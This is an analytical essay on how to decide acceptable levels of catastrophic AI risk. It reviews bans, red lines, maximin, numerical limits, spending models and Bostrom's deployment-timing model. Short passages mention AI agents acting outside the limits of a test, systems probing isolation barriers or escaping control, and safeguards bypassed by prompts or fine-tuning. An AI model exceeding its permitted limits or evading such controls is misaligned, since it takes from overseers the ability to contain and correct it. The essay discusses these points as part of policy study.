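Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, would almost certainly kill everyone. They want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the treaty they propose would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

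Anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost certain would support a ban whether they were avoiding the worst case or optimising expected outcomes. The choice of rule matters for people who want a ban but put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or refuse to give a figure.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is narrower. Its organisers launched it at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, and asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, such as control nuclear weapons or self-replicate without permission. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, whose supporters thought some risks so bad that governments should prohibit them rather than manage them. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues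 (2025) similarly call intolerable risks "absolute" and think no benefit could justify them.

A red line is useful in practice because people can see when somebody crosses it. A company allowed to weigh benefits against harms can nearly always find a benefit. But it is hard to say where the line should be, because AI abilities grow gradually and much of the knowledge that helps people make vaccines also helps them make weapons.

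Raman and colleagues reply that developers should stop well short of an intolerable level of ability. If a model as skilled as a human expert in biological weapons would be intolerable, they suggest setting the threshold at perhaps half that level for models that developers plan to let anyone download, because nobody can recall such a model. They also warn against treating every detectable increase in ability as intolerable, since this would discourage developers from looking for small increases.

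### When is maximin reasonable?

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described three conditions that make maximin a sensible rule:

- The people choosing have no reliable probabilities.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.
- They care little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin secures.

Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), used these conditions to defend precaution about environmental threats, and added that the threats must be realistic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Maximin* (2020), thinks maximin is usually a terrible rule for regulators. He accepts that it may make sense when they can't assign probabilities and the worst case is grave, but finds it much harder to defend if removing the danger would also mean giving up very large gains.

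Loss of control over AI probably meets the first condition, since experts' estimates of its probability are so far apart. It meets the second because nothing is much worse than extinction. A general ban has trouble meeting the third because it could give up large benefits. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Sunstein calls such possibilities "miracles" and treats them as the mirror image of worst cases. A ban also wouldn't fully secure a minimum, because people would still face other threats to civilisation, and a country that attacked a rival's data centres to enforce the ban could start a war.

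Supporters of a ban can answer that the cures are as speculative as the catastrophe, so a sceptic who dismisses one should be wary of the other. They can also argue for a temporary halt, which would only delay the benefits. This strengthens their case, but the benefits would still come too late for people who die during the delay.

Narrow red lines come much closer to meeting the third condition. The United States would gain little by letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, since it can already retaliate from submarines. Forbidding models to help design a more transmissible pathogen would prevent some legitimate research, but the loss would be very small compared with that from halting AI development. Maximin therefore supports a short list of prohibitions far better than a general ban.

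### Limits and safety cases

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the thresholds at which risks from their models would be intolerable. Raman and colleagues wrote their recommendations partly to help companies do this. Most of their thresholds are qualitative. For example, a model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources such as scientific papers. Where a number would help, they often write "x%" for others to fill in. They want governments to decide how much harm society will accept and developers to prove that they stay below that level.

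Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to unquantified safety claims. They take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide whether to accept it. AI companies both estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West think a company offers only "a veneer of safety" if it promises that its model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" but neither defines the term nor gives a probability.

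The proposed remedy is for democratic institutions to set numerical limits on risk. The proposal mainly concerns military systems and critical infrastructure, where engineers already use such limits. Under the most demanding of four common grades, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Testers can run enough trials to check this for software with one well-defined task, but not to check the chance that a general-purpose model helps to start a war. A number for that risk could therefore give as much false assurance as the phrases it replaced.

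A limit can still be useful if it applies to something testers can measure. They can count how often a safeguard lets a dangerous request through, even if they can't say how likely a catastrophe is. Sandia's engineers did much the same when they tested individual strong links to a failure rate of one in a thousand, instead of testing whole weapons to one in a million.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers should write safety cases that cover a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to its retirement. AI safety cases have mostly argued at the end of development that tests found nothing too dangerous. In aviation, they explain, an engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds at it is only one of the checks. Without a similar approach in AI, they fear "paper safety", in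 which staff write the document to justify a decision they have already made. The fantasy documents that Lee Clarke described had much the same fault.

They also see a difficulty in applying ordinary risk assessment to extinction, and they propose ALARP as a solution. Assessors combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and the severity of extinction looks infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would outweigh every other consideration. Under ALARP, a developer may stop adding safeguards once the next would cost grossly more than it is worth. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss, so ALARP helps only after somebody has put a finite value on extinction.

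If regulators valued each life at $1.3 million, the figure that Glennerster, Snyder and Tan used for pandemics, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of about $10 quadrillion. A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth about $10 billion, and a regulator who allowed costs of up to ten times the benefit could require a company to spend $100 billion on it. If the safeguard cut the chance by only one in a billion, the limit would be $100 million, but no test could tell the two safeguards apart.

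### How much to spend

The economist Charles Jones has asked how much AI risk people should accept and how much they should pay to reduce it. *The AI Dilemma* (2024) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People who are already comfortable gain less and less from extra income, so growth alone may not justify much risk. Extra years of life lose value more slowly, and Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces death rates.

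Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head of $85,000. He then allows for money not always buying safety. In his main case the danger lasts ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that half. A simple test shows whether any spending is worthwhile:

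spend nothing if ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's national income would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of income. In the main case their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is justified. If the risk were a tenth as large, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero.

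| Assumed chance of extinction | Best yearly spending, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% | About 33% |
| 10% | About 40% |

The first four answers are Jones's, and the last two come from solving his equation for higher risks. The recommended budget is zero until the risk reaches about 0.2%, then rises quickly to more than $7,000 per American per year at 0.5%. The last two rows matter because the median AI researcher in a large survey he cites put the risk at 5% or 10%. Governments have never had to spend a third of national income on a research problem, and nobody knows whether doing so would remove a quarter of the risk or none of it.

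Jones tried to allow for this by running 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. His more modest conclusion, that society is very likely spending too little, is better supported. About two-thirds of the simulations justified spending at least 1% of national income, even though he counted only people alive today. The conclusion still depends on his guesses about how much spending would reduce the risk.

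### When to build it

Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, compares it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance x that it kills everyone, therefore lengthens the average life if

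(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

He doesn't recommend launching at 97%, because waiting may make the system safer. But people die during the wait. A stripped-down version of his model shows the trade-off:

keep waiting while P × g > h × (1 − P)

P is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, g is the proportion by which a year of safety work reduces it, and h is the yearly chance of losing the benefits by waiting. Suppose P starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year:

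| What waiting puts at risk | h | Launch when P falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people alive now, at Bostrom's average death rate | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Lives of people alive now, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 7% | 19 years |
| Humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | 37 years |

Bostrom gets an annual death rate of 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years people have left. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The rate will rise as the people now alive grow older, so the right figure for a short delay is between the two, probably nearer the lower one. His model may therefore recommend launching too early.

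The third row makes a bigger difference. Someone who cares mainly about future generations loses little by waiting, because a few decades are short compared with humanity's possible future. Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of existing people. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk but had left this out for length. He added that finding the best date would require weighing other factors. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls the paper a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that selfish people should accept a higher risk.

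Expected-value calculations therefore can't determine how much risk to accept until somebody decides whose future counts. That decision is political and moral, and a government that published only the final percentage would be hiding it.

### Any acceptable outcome

In earlier work Bostrom proposed a rule for people who want to help humanity in the long run, which he called maxipok. They should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe:

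choose the a with the largest Σ p(s) × k(a, s), adding over all states s

where k is 1 if the outcome is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The rule sets a standard for outcomes, as a satisficer would, and then maximises the chance of meeting it. The last row of the timing table roughly follows this rule.

The attraction of minimising the probability of catastrophe is that nobody has to compare one good future with another. The rule still requires a judgement about probabilities, though perhaps only about which policy makes a catastrophe less likely.

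William MacAskill and other researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, object to maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome, because acceptable futures may differ enormously in value. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a future worth 50, while another gives an 89% chance and a future worth 80. Maxipok favours the first, but if catastrophe is worth 0, the second has the higher expected value, about 71 compared with 45. The researchers think such choices could be common, because decisions about who controls advanced AI might shape society for a very long time.

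Bostrom described maxipok as a rule of thumb with exceptions. He also counts a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so the rule would reject some permanent dictatorships. Its defenders can also argue that people know more about preventing disasters than about choosing among distant good futures. But AI policy distributes power as well as reducing risk. Maxipok would require officials to give one company control of all advanced AI if that cut the risk of existential catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, provided the result itself fell just short of such a catastrophe.

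### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three possible sources for such an estimate. Insurers use past frequencies, but no past events are similar enough to an AI catastrophe. Astronomers can calculate the paths of asteroids, but AI researchers have no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement, and a good record of forecasting elections or wars is weak evidence of skill at forecasting events that almost never happen.

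A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 supports them. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Governments could protect whistleblowers, help defenders use AI to find weaknesses in software before attackers do, and require companies to report incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because one failure could then affect everyone.

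Like robust satisficing, resilience avoids relying on a single guess. But choosing it still involves a judgement about probability, even if no one states it. A government that chooses resilience over a halt is betting that an AI disaster would leave people the time and the means to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor support that bet because they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. If it spreads faster, resilience might do little against a system that people could no longer control.

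Their objection also undermines any claim that the best budget is 15.8% of national income. It does less damage to break-even figures like those in the smallpox study, because officials who disagree about the risk might still all place it above the break-even point for a cheap precaution, such as incident reporting.

### Two worst cases again

AI presents two worst cases, much as nuclear weapons did for their commanders. A country might lose control of a powerful system, or fall so far behind a rival that the rival could dictate terms. Moving faster makes the second less likely but the first more likely, so worst-case avoidance again gives no clear guidance. Falling behind may also lead to a loss of control, if the rival that pulls ahead is careless with its own system.

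During the Cold War, a country with a few nuclear-armed submarines at sea could retaliate even if its enemy had many more missiles. The comparison with AI fails on this important point, because nobody knows whether a modest AI system could protect a country against a much more advanced one. Nuclear weapons may still deter a rival with better AI, unless that AI helps the rival find the submarines.

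Khlaaf and Myers West doubt the parallel with nuclear weapons altogether. They argue that AI is not itself a weapon and that its military value is hard to demonstrate, whereas the effects of a nuclear test were plain to see. They think companies use talk of an arms race to justify looser safety limits, and that unreliable systems would weaken the armed forces that adopted them. If they are right, rushing is a poor way to keep up with rivals, even apart from the safety risks.

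The airborne alert ended after missiles had made it unnecessary. This suggests that AI companies and governments might find it easier to slow down if they had another way to protect their position, such as an agreement that lets each side verify that the other has slowed down too.

### Safeguards without physics

When Sandia's engineers couldn't measure the risk, they could rely on physical facts such as a weak link's low melting point, but AI developers have nothing as dependable.

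Developers can isolate an AI system from the internet, but a capable system, unlike stray current, might search the barrier for gaps. In 2026, OpenAI's agents acted outside the limits of a test. People who want to misuse a model can also try thousands of prompts, whereas a strong link has to resist only accidental signals. Raman and colleagues judged in 2025 that users could bypass virtually all safeguards on models with clever prompts or remove them with further training. Developers also have no weak link that would disable every copy of a stolen model.

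Removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data may be the closest equivalent, since a model is less able to help build a weapon if it never learned how. Feakins and colleagues say a safety case should cover this decision, but they doubt that developers can remove all such knowledge from so much text. Developers can also have a second AI system monitor the first, but the two may make the same mistakes if they were trained on much the same data.

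Sandia's broader advice, to design for accidents that nobody has foreseen, still applies. An AI developer can limit what a model can reach, on the assumption that it will misbehave. This is harder for a product whose value comes from its access to email, software and money.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think civil reactors are a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons, which governments control centrally and have clear physical constraints. A reactor, like an AI system, is a useful commercial product that could do more damage than its owner could pay for. American law caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap doesn't limit the harm. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $100 trillion of damage can lose only 1% of that amount. Even if it calculates its own expected losses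 perfectly, it will take far too much risk, which is a good reason for regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Reactors are a less useful guide to what the limit should be, because engineers know far more about how reactors fail than about how AI systems fail. As Jackson and colleagues note, an AI system can fail in ways that hide the errors in its output, so even a count of past failures may be too low.

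### Making it and using it

Neustadt and Fineberg thought American officials should have separated the decision to make swine flu vaccine from the decision to inject it. Bostrom recommends something similar for superintelligence. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest during this pause, because researchers could study the system itself.

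A vaccine stored in a warehouse harms nobody, but Kierans and colleagues warn that advanced AI can be dangerous before its release, since a thief could steal it, it could escape control, or the company could use it internally to build its successor. A pause therefore protects people only if the company can secure the system and leave it largely unused. Competitors would also be catching up during the pause. Bostrom himself cautions that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

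A more reliable lesson comes from early 2020, when Britain had no agreed triggers for Covid restrictions. AI developers and governments could decide in advance which test results would stop a release and who could overrule that decision. They would also need to rehearse more than one kind of disaster.

Unlike most AI risks, pandemics have a long record from which economists can estimate how often they occur. Economists' estimates of expected deaths still differed by a factor of three, so estimates for AI are bound to be worse. This uncertainty matters less for pandemics started with AI's help, because a country needs much the same vaccine factories, protective equipment and disease monitoring whether a pathogen comes from an animal, a laboratory or someone who used AI to design it. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan found that the vaccine capacity would be worth far more than its cost without considering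 AI, so a government can justify building it without knowing how likely AI is to help someone start a pandemic.
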